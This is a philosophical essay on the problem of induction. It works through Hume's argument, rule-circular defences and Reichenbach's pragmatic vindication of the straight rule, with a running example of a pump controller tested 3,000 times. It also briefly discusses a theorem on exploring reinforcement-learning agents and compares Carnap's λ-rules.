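# Justifying inferences from tested cases to untested ones

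## Stating what is inferred from what

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, where the premises do not guarantee the conclusion. People rely on it when they eat from a new loaf of bread or put a machine into service after testing it. The problem of induction is whether anything justifies this practice. The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic statement of it in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* points out that the debate is older than the *Treatise*. Before the twentieth century, almost nobody thought that Hume had a problem with induction. In the 1930s the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought Hume's argument unassailable but defended induction on the weaker ground that if any method can find stable frequencies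 in the world, induction will find them too. How much this defense is worth depends on what one hopes to infer and from what evidence.

### Three conclusions from 3,000 tests

A manufacturer has built an electronic controller for a water pump. In each test, an engineer brings the controller to a temperature between 0 and 40 °C, starts the pump, and records a pass if the controller keeps the water pressure within set limits. The controller has passed all 3,000 tests. A customer now wants to use it at −20 °C as well.

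The customer might draw any of three conclusions. The next-run conclusion is that the next run under the test conditions will pass. The long-run conclusion is that the failure rate over an endless series of such runs is near zero. The cold conclusion, the one the customer is paying for, is that the controller will work at −20 °C.

The next-run conclusion can be true when the long-run conclusion is false, since a controller that fails one run in ten will probably pass the next one. A failure on the next run would refute the next-run conclusion but barely count against the long-run one, because a failure rate near zero still allows some failures. The next-run conclusion also doesn't have to be inferred from the long-run one. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the nineteenth-century logician John Venn allowed that one can infer from a record of black ravens that the next raven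 will be black, without first concluding that all ravens are black. The conclusion about cold follows from neither of the others, because a controller that never failed between 0 and 40 °C could still contain a relay that sticks in frost.

### Deduction and induction

Nobody can deduce any of the three from the test record. An argument is deductively valid if its premises are inconsistent with the denial of its conclusion. One example is "All 3,000 recorded runs passed; run 1,412 is on the record; so run 1,412 passed." Its conclusion can't be false if the premises are true, because it adds nothing to them. The conclusion of "All 3,000 recorded runs passed; so run 3,001 will pass" does add something, which can be false even though the record is true. Philosophers call this second kind of reasoning ampliative.

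A valid deductive argument also stays valid whatever premises are added to it, whereas new information can undermine an inductive argument. In *Tracking Track Records*, the philosopher of science Peter Lipton (2000) imagines assistants who know that he hopes all ravens are black and therefore show him only black ones. An engineer would bias the evidence in the same way by repeating every failed pump test until it passed and recording only the pass. The record would still show 3,000 passes out of 3,000, but it would support very little.

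The philosopher P. F. Strawson explained why it doesn't help to turn the inference into a deduction by adding the premise that untested runs turn out like tested ones. If the premise is a contingent claim about the world, it needs its own justification, which raises the same problem again. If it is a necessary truth, it is redundant, because the test results would entail the conclusion without it.

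The customer may have got the conclusion from a salesman or a hunch, but Hume's question is what justifies such a conclusion. Wesley Salmon, who wrote at length on Hume's problem, separates this question from the question of how people discover conclusions about the unobserved.

### Hume's argument

The induction would have been a deduction if its premises had included a version of the *uniformity principle*, the claim that unobserved cases resemble observed ones in the respect that matters. Hume wrote that if reason took us from the observed to the unobserved, it would have to rely on the principle that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". He did not settle which respects matter, a gap that Nelson Goodman later made notorious with his invented colour word "grue".

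The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument from eight premises. With the pump in place of Hume's bread, and the intermediate conclusions written in, it goes like this:

1. There are only two kinds of argument: a priori arguments, which owe nothing to observation, and arguments from experience.
2. Any inference from the 3,000 runs to an untested run presupposes the uniformity principle.
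3. An a priori argument can establish only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. One can deny the uniformity principle without contradiction.
5. So no a priori argument establishes the uniformity principle.
6. Any argument from experience for the uniformity principle presupposes the uniformity principle.
7. An argument for a principle may not presuppose that same principle.
8. So no argument from experience establishes the uniformity principle.
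9. So no argument of either kind establishes it.
10. Without an argument for the principle, there is no chain of reasoning to any conclusion that presupposes it, and so none from the 3,000 runs to an untested run.
11. An inference with no chain of reasoning from its premises to its conclusion has no justification.
12. So the inference from the 3,000 runs to an untested run has no justification.

Step 4 rests on the fact that anyone can picture the alternative. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, his shorter version of 1748, Hume describes a body that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way but tastes of salt or feels like fire, and trees that flourish in December and decay in June. These things do not happen, but the descriptions contain no contradiction. There is also no contradiction in supposing that the pump stops on run 3,001, with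 the same controller and the same water, at the same 20 °C. Hume claims only that no reasoning independent of observation can exclude such an outcome, not that it is likely.

An a priori argument might still show that a pass is probable, though not certain, and philosophers have attempted several. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many now think that no purely a priori argument can show this, because the probability calculations need empirical assumptions before they yield a prediction.

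An engineer is most likely to object to step 6. The engineer might cite the manufacturer's service records, showing that controllers which pass thousands of tests have usually gone on working in the field. But those records cover other controllers in past years. Anyone who uses them to predict how this controller will work next year already assumes that unobserved controllers resemble observed ones.

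Opening the casing does not get around the difficulty either. Suppose the engineer explains the 3,000 passes by the parts: this relay closes at this voltage, this chip reads the sensor correctly. Hume considered the eighteenth-century form of this move, which explains the regular effects of an object by a hidden power in it. Grant the power, he replied, and past experience shows at most that the object had it then. That the relay will close at the same voltage tomorrow is one more inference from observed cases. If the engineer backs it with the physics of relays, the question returns about the physics. (The move may still be worth making, since the physics rests on far more observations than 3,000. It just does not end the regress.)

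It is also a puzzle why the number of tests matters. Nobody puts a controller into service after one test, but Hume argued that if we reached a conclusion about untested cases by reason alone, we could reach it as well from one case as from a hundred cases exactly like it.

Step 11 is the only step that moves from a claim about reasoning to a claim about justification, and it is doubtful whether Hume held it. The modern interpreters Don Garrett and David Owen read him as doing something closer to cognitive psychology, denying that a process of reasoning produces our expectations and attributing them to custom instead. Hume wrote that as an agent he was "quite satisfied in the point", so he would presumably have installed the pump, but that as a philosopher he wanted to know the foundation of the inference. Later defenders of induction have still had to answer the argument that includes step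 11.

Hume's argument applies equally to all three conclusions about the pump. He asked why experience should be "extended to future times, and to other objects". Run 3,001 at 20 °C is a future case, and a run at −20 °C is also a different kind of case. The argument's twelve steps give no reason to trust the cold conclusion less than the next-run conclusion, yet no competent engineer would treat them alike. Lipton proposes that an induction is weak if the evidence would have been the same whether or not the hypothesis were true. If the controller often failed in ordinary use, 3,000 tests would very probably have produced some failures, but if it failed only in frost, all 3,000 would still have been passes. Lipton admits that his criterion is too simple, and it doesn't answer Hume, because judging what the results would have been takes background knowledge that itself came from experience.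 But it does separate better inductions from worse ones, which Hume's argument was never meant to do.

### Defending induction by its own record

Some philosophers accept that the defence of induction goes in a circle and deny that the circle is a bad one. They draw on a distinction that Richard Braithwaite made in 1953. An argument is *premise-circular* if its conclusion is already among its premises, and such an argument gives nobody a reason to believe anything. An argument is *rule-circular* if it concludes that a rule of inference is reliable and uses that very rule to get there. For example:

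> Most inductive inferences so far have had true conclusions. So most inductive inferences have true conclusions.

The premise concerns past inferences only, so it does not contain the conclusion. The step from one to the other, however, is an induction.

James Van Cleve and David Papineau both defended arguments of this kind, and their defence depends on a view about knowledge. Papineau (1993) contrasts an account of knowledge based on reliability with the older Cartesian one based on certainty. If a method only has to be reliable to produce knowledge, people can gain knowledge by using it before they have shown that it is reliable, and can even use it to learn that it is reliable. Defenders add that deduction faces the same difficulty, since anyone who argues for modus ponens, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", has to use modus ponens to do so.

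Lipton makes the procedure look ordinary, since engineers routinely check instruments by their track records. The engineer on the pump tests compares a pressure gauge's past readings with those of a reference gauge and, because they agree, trusts the gauge tomorrow. Calling the gauge accurate merely because one has always believed its readings would be worthless. Lipton calls this fault self-certification. The record of induction need not have it, because people have independent evidence of whether past predictions came true. Lipton grants that this argument will not persuade a sceptic who refuses to use induction at all, but he thinks it has some force for everyone else.

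The trouble comes from a rule that nobody uses. Counterinduction is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has mostly happened. From run 2 onwards, a counterinductivist watching the pump tests would have predicted a failure every time, and would have been wrong 2,999 times in a row. Confronted with this record, the counterinductivist has an answer ready:

> Most counterinductive inferences so far have had false conclusions. So the next one will have a true conclusion.

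That reasoning is correct by the counterinductive rule. The argument is rule-circular in exactly the same way as the inductive one, and it supports a method that has always failed.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that an inferential practice is acceptable until someone gives a specific reason to doubt it, and that the failures of counterinduction are such a reason. But past failures count against a method only if we expect them to continue, and that expectation is itself inductive. The reply therefore cannot decide between induction and counterinduction without already favouring induction.

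Papineau acknowledged that the argument is "not supposed to do very much". It serves only as a consistency check. If most past inductions had failed, people who reason inductively would have had to conclude that their own method was unreliable, and it is useful to know that they are not in that position. But this hardly helps the customer with the pump, who never doubted induction in general and wants to know about −20 °C.

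### Reliability and optimality

The rule-circular defence gives up step 7 to keep the ambitious aim of providing a *reliability justification*, which is a reason to think that a method's conclusions are true, or usually true. An *optimality justification* is a reason to think that no rival does better than a given method at a stated aim, whether or not the method achieves it.

Reichenbach gave the example of a physician who cannot promise that surgery will help a very sick patient, only that nothing else could. The physician has a reason to operate without having a reason to expect a recovery. Later writers called this kind of justification a *vindication*, which justifies choosing a method as a means to an aim, without any claim that the method will succeed.

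An optimal method can be of little use when every available method is poor. Suppose that at −20 °C the controller failed half its runs at random. A customer who predicted each outcome by tossing a coin would be right about half the time, and no other method would do better on average. The coin toss would therefore be optimal, even though it would not keep the cellar from flooding.

An optimality justification is compatible with the first ten of Hume's twelve steps. Its defender can grant that no chain of reasoning leads from the test record to the outcome of run 3,001, but rejects step 11, the premise that an inference without such a chain has no justification of any kind. Gerhard Schurz, a contemporary philosopher who defends induction by way of optimality, takes Hume to have concluded that induction is "not capable of any rational justification whatsoever". Steps 1 to 10, if sound, show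 only that nobody can give a reliability justification.

The optimality argument must itself escape the dilemma, and it can, because its conclusion is about methods and doesn't predict the course of nature. A statement like "If there is a stable frequency to find, this rule will find it" can be proved mathematically. Denying it would be a contradiction, so step 3 is no obstacle. But the conclusion is conditional, and the proof doesn't establish whether the pump has a stable failure rate.

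An optimality justification also supports only conclusions that fall within its stated aim. Reichenbach aimed to find the value at which a frequency settles as cases go on without end. His rule, now known as the straight rule, uses the frequency observed so far as the estimate of that value. For the controller, this gives an estimated long-run failure rate of zero between 0 and 40 °C. Reichenbach's aim does not cover the outcome of run 3,001 or the controller's performance in the winter at −20 °C.

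## Running Reichenbach's argument step by step

The straight rule is supposed to find the value at which a frequency settles. Reichenbach's argument depends almost entirely on the definition of "settles," so we need that definition before asking whether anyone should use the rule.

### When a frequency settles

The relative frequency of failures after n runs, fₙ for short, is the number of failures so far divided by n. The *limiting relative frequency* is the value that fₙ comes arbitrarily close to, and stays close to, as the runs go on without end. In mathematical terms:

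The frequency fₙ has the limit p if, for every ε > 0, there is a number N such that fₙ is within ε of p for every n ≥ N.

ε is a tolerance that someone picks, and N is the run from which the frequency stays within that tolerance of the limit. Suppose a controller fails on every tenth run and passes the rest, so the limit of its failure rate is 0.1. If the tolerance is 0.01, N is 90, because the observed rate stays within 0.01 of 0.1 from run 90 onwards. If the tolerance is 0.001, N is 900. Smaller tolerances take longer to meet, but there is an N for each of them.

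Some sequences have no limit. For example, a controller might pass once, fail twice, pass four times, fail eight times, and so on, with each block of identical results twice as long as the last.

| Latest block | Runs so far | Passes so far | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 failures | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 passes | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 failures | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 passes | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
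| 32 failures | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 64 passes | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |

At the end of every block of failures the share of passes is exactly 1/3, and at the end of every block of passes it is slightly above 2/3. The share keeps swinging between these levels because each block is one run longer than all the earlier blocks combined. It therefore has no limit. If it had a limit p, it would have to stay within 0.1 of p from some run onwards, which is impossible because 1/3 and 2/3 are more than 0.2 apart. Someone who applied the straight rule to this controller would keep revising the estimate up and down for ever.

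Reichenbach required only that some series of events have a limit and that people can describe the rest in terms of them. He called a series that can be described this way reducible, and the block sequence is an example. Runs 1, 4 to 7, 16 to 31 and so on all pass, and runs 2 to 3, 8 to 15, 32 to 63 and so on all fail, so each of these two sub-series has a limit. The reduction only helps an observer who has worked out where the blocks begin and end.

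### From the definition to the rule

Reichenbach gave his argument in *Experience and Prediction* (1938) and returned to it in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, an extract from the earlier book, he says that the purpose of induction is to find series in which the frequency has a limit. He regarded this as a broader aim than Hume's, since a regularity without exceptions is the special case where the limit is 1.

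For a single sequence, the argument goes like this:

1. Either the sequence has a limiting relative frequency or it does not.
2. If it has one, then anyone who applies the straight rule again after each new case will, after finitely many cases, have an estimate within any chosen tolerance of the limit, and later estimates will stay within it.
3. If it has none, no method will find one.
4. So if any method finds the limiting relative frequency, the straight rule does, and someone who wants to find it loses nothing by using the rule.

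This is an *asymptotic argument*, an argument for a method from what it achieves in the limit of endless data.

Premise 1 is a truth of logic when it is about a single sequence, which either has a limit or does not. In Shaffer's reconstruction in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction* (2017), the premise is that nature as a whole either is uniform or is not. Following Salmon, Shaffer objects that uniformity comes in degrees, which makes this version more doubtful. The objection doesn't apply to the single-sequence version, because having a limit is not a matter of degree.

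Premise 2 needs a short proof. Suppose the failure rate has a limit p and the customer wants an estimate within 0.01 of it. By the definition of a limit, the observed frequency stays within 0.01 of p from some run N onwards. The straight rule's estimate after any run is the frequency observed so far, so it also stays within 0.01 of p from run N onwards. The same reasoning works for every other tolerance.

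The proof uses nothing but the definition and a statement of the rule, so Hume's dilemma does not touch it. It is not an empty result, though, since some rules fail the same test. Reichenbach considered someone who always adds a fixed amount to the observed frequency. An engineer might do this out of caution, by always adding 0.05 to the observed failure rate. If the limit is 0.02, the engineer's estimates approach 0.07, and from some run onwards every one of them is wrong by nearly 0.05. (An engineer whose safety margin shrank to zero as the tests went on would get to 0.02 in the end, so the straight rule is not the only rule with this guarantee.)

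Premise 3 is trivial if success means finding a limit. The block sequence has no limit, so no method, including the straight rule, can find one, although anyone who knew the lengths of the blocks could predict every run.

The conclusion is that no rival can achieve Reichenbach's aim where the straight rule fails. If a sequence has no limit, the rule will not find one, but Reichenbach writes in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability* that "no other method will find it, either". He compares the user of induction to Magellan, who had to sail along the coast to find a passage through the Americas, with no guarantee that one existed. In the 1938 book he uses the example of a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. Nobody can tell the man whether there are fish, but Reichenbach advises him to cast his net anyway, because he is certain to catch nothing if he doesn't.

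These comparisons are imperfect. Reichenbach himself points out that the physician knows from experience that surgery is the patient's only hope, and so already relies on induction, whereas the proof of premise 2 does not. A fisherman who casts his net risks very little, and it is not yet clear whether the same is true of someone who acts on an induction.

### What the user of the rule is entitled to

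A person who accepts the argument still has no reason to believe that the failure rate is near zero. Reichenbach knew this and proposed that the conclusion of an induction is a *posit*, a statement that we treat as true although we don't know whether it is, much as a gambler backs a horse.

Reichenbach distinguished two sorts of posit. Someone who bets that a die will not land on 1 knows how good the bet is, because the probability is 5/6. He called that number the weight of the posit, and he called a posit *appraised* if its weight is known. The customer who posits a failure rate near zero based on 3,000 passes has no such number, so this posit is *blind*. According to Reichenbach, it is the best posit available, but nobody can tell how good it is. He thought it was tolerable because the customer can correct it after every further run, and the corrections must lead to the limit if there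 is one.

More knowledge sometimes turns a blind posit into an appraised one. In Reichenbach's example, there are three urns, whose shares of white balls are 1/4, 2/4 and 3/4. Somebody picks an urn at random, draws a ball four times, putting it back each time, and gets three white balls. The straight rule gives 3/4 as the share of white balls in that urn. The chances of drawing three white balls and one black from the urns with shares of 3/4, 2/4 and 1/4 are in the ratio 27:16:3, so the posit of 3/4 has a weight of 27/46, or about 0.59. Suppose instead that there are twenty urns, nineteen with a share of 1/4 and one with 3/4. The same four draws then give the posit of 3/4 a weight of 9/28, or about 0.32. Here Reichenbach would overrule the straight rule and posit 1/4.

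The example shows that the same observations can deserve very different amounts of trust. In the example, though, we know which shares are possible and how many urns there are of each kind. Outside games of chance, we have to estimate these from further observed frequencies, which requires further posits. Reichenbach concluded that we can give any blind posit a weight, but only by making new blind posits. We can't appraise all of them at once, and Reichenbach accepted that "the system of knowledge, as a whole, is a blind posit".

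The philosopher Laurence BonJour could not see how this argument answers Hume. In a passage that Shaffer quotes, he says that it gives no reason to think inductive conclusions are likely to be true, and that it is compatible with the deepest scepticism. Both points are correct, but whether they count against the argument depends on what one wants a justification to do.

Herbert Feigl, a member of the Vienna Circle, answered this in *The Logical Character of the Principle of Induction* (1934) by arguing that the basic principle of induction is a rule of procedure, not a proposition, and so is neither true nor false. It is comparable to the rules that permit steps in a deductive proof, except that it doesn't guarantee success. If it were a claim about the world, it would itself need inductive support. In a note to the paper, Feigl welcomed Reichenbach to this view after "an Odyssey of attempts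 to found induction on probability".

In 1950 he named two things that people might want when they ask for a justification. To *validate* a claim or a rule is to derive it from principles that one already accepts, as when an engineer shows that a test procedure follows from the accepted theory of measurement. The most basic principles can't be validated, because there is nothing further to derive them from. They can still be *vindicated*, that is, justified as means to an end. BonJour is asking for something like a validation, while Reichenbach offers a vindication.

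I think the distinction settles what kind of argument Reichenbach gave, but not how good it is. A vindication is good for someone only to the extent that its goal matches theirs. The customer with the pump wants to know, by a certain date, whether to install one controller in one cellar, and has little interest in the limit of an endless sequence.

### No sample is ever large enough

The proof of premise 2 shows that the estimate is good from some run N onward, but not whether N is 300 or 300 million.

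Cleverer mathematics could not fill this gap in the proof, because any finite beginning is compatible with any limit. If the controller fails on every run after the 3,000 passes, the failure rate is 0.9 by run 30,000, and its limit is 1. If it instead fails on every second run after the passes, the limit is 1/2. In general, if the failure rate among the m runs after the tests is g, the overall failure rate is g × m/(3,000 + m). As m grows, m/(3,000 + m) approaches 1, so the overall rate approaches whatever limit g has. The 3,000 tests therefore have no influence on the limit, and three billion tests would have none either.

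So the customer can follow the straight rule for a lifetime and still be as wrong as possible on the last day, without contradicting premise 2. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, mentions several philosophers who made this objection but does not find it devastating. He replies that the rule still leads to the limit eventually, if there is one, and he takes the fact that we never know whether we have reached it as a sign that science is open-ended. That seems a fair reply on behalf of science, which can go on collecting data indefinitely, but it is less reassuring for someone who has to decide by a deadline.

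Reichenbach also says that infinite sequences are an idealisation, like lines without width in geometry, and that in applications people are looking for a *practical limit*. A sequence has a practical limit if it shows convergence within a number of cases that is large but still within reach of human experience. This definition excludes sequences that converge too late for anyone to notice, but includes those that converge for a long while and then diverge.

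For a pump this is clearly the better notion. Every controller eventually wears out and, if nobody repairs it, fails on every later attempt. The literal limit of its failure rate is therefore 1, however well it worked before. A customer who expects to start the pump 50,000 times before replacing it cares whether the failure rate settles early and stays steady until run 50,000.

Reichenbach then repeated his argument for practical limits. If the sequence has a practical limit, people who use the straight rule will find it in time to make use of it. If it doesn't, there was nothing of practical use to find. He treated late convergence the same as no convergence, because we cannot rule out either, and a justification that holds despite one possibility also holds despite the other. He thought we would have a reason to stop trying only if we knew we would fail.

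I find this convincing as a defence of trying the rule, but it does not answer the question about sample size. The new version of premise 2 is in effect that the rule will find the failure rate early enough to be useful if the rate settles that early. The customer wants to know whether the controller's failure rate had settled by run 3,000, and the 3,000 results are the same whether it had or not. Switching to finite sequences doesn't help, as Reichenbach also notes, because we want to know the frequency before we have gone through the whole sequence. To say how many tests are enough, one has to assume something about how the controller produces its results, and the argument was supposed to work without any such assumption.

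### From the limit to the next run

Suppose the customer now learns that the limiting failure rate between 0 and 40 °C is zero. It still doesn't follow that run 3,001 will pass, because the result of any single run makes no difference to the limit. A sequence with one failure has a limiting failure rate of zero, and so does one with a million failures, or even infinitely many if they get rarer and rarer.

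The limit also leaves out information about the next run. Reichenbach counts a strictly alternating sequence of two outcomes as a proper probability sequence. A controller that alternately passed and failed would have a limiting failure rate of 1/2, as would one that failed at random half the time. Anyone who had noticed the alternation would know the result of the first controller's next run, but nobody would know the result of the second's.

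We need a further rule to get from a limit to a decision about a single case, and Reichenbach's is to bet on the more frequent outcome. In *Probability and Induction*, the fifth chapter of *Experience and Prediction*, he insists that a probability belongs to a class of events and never to a single event. Strictly speaking, the next throw of a die has no probability of landing on a number other than 1. But someone who always bets on the more frequent outcome will be right more often in the long run than someone who doesn't. So he thinks we should stay at home when the forecast is bad. The day may turn out fine, but if we follow this policy for all our excursions, we will be caught in the rain as seldom as possible.

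One objection is that some decisions come up only once. The customer may buy only one pump in a lifetime. Reichenbach replies that the series doesn't have to consist of decisions of the same kind. Pressing a doorbell, posting a letter, waiting for a tram and buying a pump all depend on probabilities, and together they make up one long series. A policy of always assuming the more probable outcome does well over that whole series.

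He also had to say which class to use, since every event belongs to many. His example is a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis. The death rate among men of forty differs from the rate among people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach advises taking the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, here forty-year-old men with tuberculosis, and he shows why narrower is better. Suppose an outcome occurs in half of the cases in some class, so that we are right half the time if we always bet on it. If the class divides equally into one part where the outcome occurs in a quarter of the cases and another where it occurs in three quarters, we can bet against it in the first part and on it in the second, and be right 75 per cent of the time.

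This advice is sensible and helps the customer judge a run at 20 °C, but it is almost no help for a run at −20 °C, because there are no statistics for cold runs. The narrowest class that includes a cold run and has statistics is something like "all runs of this controller", and every recorded run in that class was warm.

The reply also faces a difficulty, even for warm runs. It justifies a decision about one case by appeal to a long series of decisions, so everything said above about the long run applies to that series too. A lifetime of decisions is finite, and no finite stretch has to resemble the limit. If the practical limit can help here, it is because a lifetime contains a great many decisions and they are small. One very large loss can outweigh thousands of successes with doorbells and trams, and it may end the series.

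### When trying is not free

Reichenbach did consider the stakes. In *Probability and Induction* he discusses whether to go to the station to meet a friend who may or may not be on the train. He would go if the probability that the friend arrives is 1/3, but not if it is 1/100. At 1/3 there are two wasted trips for every arrival, so it is worth going if leaving the friend stranded is more than twice as bad as a wasted trip. At 1/100 there are 99 wasted trips for every arrival, so it isn't worth going if leaving him stranded is less than 99 times as bad. His two judgements are therefore consistent if leaving the friend stranded is between 2 and 99 times as bad as a wasted trip.

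The same calculation applies to the pump. Suppose installing it brings a gain of 1 if it works and a loss of 1,000 if it fails, because the cellar floods. Not installing it brings no gain or loss.

| | The pump works | The pump fails |
|---|---|---|
| Install | +1 | −1,000 |
| Do not install | 0 | 0 |

If q is the probability that the pump works, the expected gain from installing it is q − 1,000 × (1 − q). This is positive only if q is greater than 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. Even at q = 0.99, the expected loss is about 9.

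So the customer needs to know whether q is above 0.999, and the vindication doesn't supply q. The posit that the failure rate is near zero is blind, which by definition means that nobody knows its weight. Using the straight rule's own estimate instead would be a mistake. After 3,000 passes in 3,000 tests, the estimated pass rate is 1. If the customer treated that as a probability, installing the pump would be right even if the loss were a billion. Installing it would also have been right after the first test, when the observed pass rate was already 1.

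The fisherman's case looks so easy because he loses almost nothing by casting a net in vain, so the −1,000 in the table becomes a 0. Casting the net is then at least as good as not casting it whatever happens, and better if there are fish. Decision theorists say that one option *dominates* the other, and the person choosing doesn't need any probabilities. Shaffer reconstructs Reichenbach's vindication using this principle and the *maximin* rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He applies them to the choice of an inductive rule by someone who has not made any inductions yet, and they may well be appropriate there. In the decision about the pump, with the flood in the table, neither option dominates, and a customer following maximin would leave the pump in its box.

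Reichenbach seems to me to treat the stakes of induction as both low and high. He writes that if we try induction and do not succeed, "well, then our trial was in vain", as if we risked only wasted effort. A page or so later he writes that in relying on induction "all our personal existence, our life itself, is at stake".

A defender could answer that people can *use* the straight rule without installing anything. They lose nothing by forming an estimate, and deciding how to act on it is a separate matter. But even someone who cares only about beliefs can suspend judgement instead of using induction or another method. Briesen, who refers to the philosopher Marc Lange for a related concern, points out that we want to avoid false beliefs as well as have true ones. If we only wanted as many true beliefs as possible, we could believe everything. Suppose that there are no limiting frequencies.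 People who use induction or any other method will then acquire false beliefs about them, while those who suspend judgement will not. In that case people do lose something by using the rule, so conclusion 4 doesn't hold if we also aim to avoid false beliefs.

Briesen thinks the only way to deal with this is probably to point out that we have to make predictions to survive. Reichenbach had said much the same about driving a car. A driver who wants to go right turns the wheel to the right, but a driver with no expectations about the effect might as well turn it to the left. The driver can't abstain, because holding the wheel still is also a way of steering. Briesen concedes that this reply makes the defence rest on a practical necessity as well as on our interest in truth.

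I think the reply succeeds for induction as a whole but fails for most particular inductions. Nobody can stop predicting altogether. Even the customer who leaves the new pump in its box relies on the old pump working, or on the cellar staying dry without one. But having to make some predictions doesn't mean the customer has to predict how this controller will behave at −20 °C. The customer can say "I don't know", keep the old pump for another winter, and test the new one in a cold chamber in the meantime.

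The only remaining support for the idea that trying is harmless is the reassurance given for blind posits, that later cases will correct a wrong estimate. This assumes that there are later cases and that the person who made the mistake can still learn from them. Magellan found his passage but died before the voyage was over, and someone who makes a wrong estimate may likewise not live to correct it.

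In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a theorem about this for agents that learn from rewards which actions to take. Such an agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, as time goes on, the reward it can expect from then on approaches what the best possible strategy would get from the same situation. The theorem assumes that the agent is certain to be asymptotically optimal in every environment that a computer program with a supply of random numbers could simulate. It also assumes that the agent's actual environment is one of these, and that the attainable reward there never approaches the highest conceivable reward. Under these assumptions, the agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

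As long as the agent gets less than the highest conceivable reward, an action it has not tried might lead to something better, and in some environment that a program could simulate, it does. An agent that never tried that action would fall short there, contradicting the first assumption. So the agent has to keep trying things, and if one of them is fatal and stays within reach, the agent will eventually try that too. The second assumption matters because an agent that was already getting almost the highest reward would have no need to explore.

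The theorem is not about the straight rule, and an observer who only counts passes and failures takes no risks. Many environments also contain nothing fatal, and much of the theory of learning agents assumes that every mistake is reversible. But the theorem does show that a guarantee about the limit is compatible with disaster along the way, and that for agents of this kind, meeting the guarantee leads to the disaster. They still meet it afterwards, because once an agent is beyond repair, even the best possible strategy would do no better from there. Similarly, a customer who installed the pump and flooded the cellar could keep recording the results of further runs, and if the failure rate had a limit, the estimates would still converge to it.

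## Choosing one rule among the many that converge

Even a customer with unlimited time could not use Reichenbach's argument to choose a rule, because infinitely many other rules have the same guarantee as the straight rule. Take the observed frequency fₙ and add a correction cₙ that shrinks to zero as the number of runs grows, like the cautious engineer's safety margin. If fₙ has the limit p, the corrected estimate has the same limit. For any tolerance ε, from some run onwards fₙ stays within ε/2 of p and cₙ stays within ε/2 of zero, so their sum stays within ε of p. Philosophers call rules of this form *asymptotic*.

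The correction can be as large as one likes early on. For example, a rule could estimate the failure rate as 1 for the first million runs, regardless of the results, and follow the observed frequency afterwards. Its correction is 1 − fₙ up to run 1,000,000 and zero from then on, so it converges to the limit whenever the straight rule does. After 3,000 passes in 3,000 tests, someone using this rule would conclude that the controller always fails. A similar rule could use 0.37 for the first million runs, or any other number between 0 and 1. The asymptotic argument therefore permits any estimate from 3,000 tests.

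Huber, in *On the Justification of Deduction and Induction*, doesn't think this refutes Reichenbach. He points out that a glass of water will quench your thirst, but so will other drinks. They are equivalent as means to that end, even if they differ in calories. Similarly, he takes the argument to show that people who want to find the limit should use the straight rule or any other rule that serves that purpose equally well. This is a fair account of what Reichenbach proved, but it doesn't help the customer, who wants an estimate after 3,000 tests, when these rules can still give very different answers.

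### Simplicity and risk

Reichenbach knew about the other rules and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, gave two reasons for preferring his own. One was that the straight rule is "easier to handle, owing to its descriptive simplicity". He meant simplicity that makes one description handier than another without making it truer, as metres are handier than yards and inches. That is a good reason for choosing between two descriptions of the same thing, but these rules give conflicting estimates. After 3,000 passes, one rule puts the controller's failure rate at 0 and another puts it at 1.

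Briesen adds that the rival rules work only because they gradually approach the straight rule, and that the straight rule is therefore more fundamental. This has some merit, since a limit is defined in terms of the observed frequency, without corrections. Convergence on the straight rule explains why the rivals eventually succeed, but it is no reason to think that the straight rule is closer to the truth at run 3,000.

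Reichenbach's other reason was that the straight rule carries the smallest risk, presumably because any correction might slow convergence, but a correction might equally speed it up. If the long-run failure rate is 1/2 and the first 3,000 runs happen to be passes, a rule that estimates 1/2 from the start is right throughout those runs, while the straight rule is far off.

The straight rule also doesn't minimise the worst possible error. Since 3,000 passes are compatible with any limiting failure rate, an estimate of 0 could be wrong by as much as 1, while an estimate of 1/2 can be wrong by at most 1/2. People who wanted to minimise their worst error would therefore estimate 1/2 regardless of the test results, and could keep Reichenbach's guarantee by switching to the observed frequency after a million runs. The customer might well prefer to add something to the observed rate, because estimating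 the failure rate too low means a flooded cellar, whereas estimating it too high means doing without a good pump.

### Salmon's two conditions

Wesley Salmon saw that the vindication depended on this. In *Should We Attempt to Justify Induction?* (1957), he treats the problem of justifying induction as one of justifying a choice among the possible inductive rules. He doesn't count something as an inductive rule if it leads from consistent premises to self-contradictory conclusions. In *On Vindicating Induction* (1963), he tried to show that every rival of the straight rule leads to such contradictions.

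He used two criteria. The first consists of the *normalizing conditions*, which require that no estimate is negative and that the estimates for a set of outcomes add up to 1 if exactly one of those outcomes must occur. These conditions eliminate some rivals. One is Huber's example of an asymptotic rule, which estimates (m + 5)/n when the outcome has occurred in m of n cases. After 3,000 passes with no failures, it estimates a failure rate of 5/3,000 and a pass rate of 3,005/3,000, which add up to more than 1. After three passes, the estimated failure rate would be 5/3.

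Other rivals survive, including a family of rules that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap published in 1952. If nᵢ of the n cases so far were of type i, and there are k types of outcome, the probability that the next case will be of type i is

(nᵢ + λ/k)/(n + λ).

The user chooses the number λ. The formula works as if there had been λ imaginary tests before the real ones, with their results spread evenly over the k types. The larger λ is, the more real results it takes to outweigh the imaginary ones. If λ is zero, the formula is the straight rule. For any other fixed λ, its difference from the observed frequency shrinks to zero as n grows, so it is an asymptotic rule. Its values for the k types always add up to 1.

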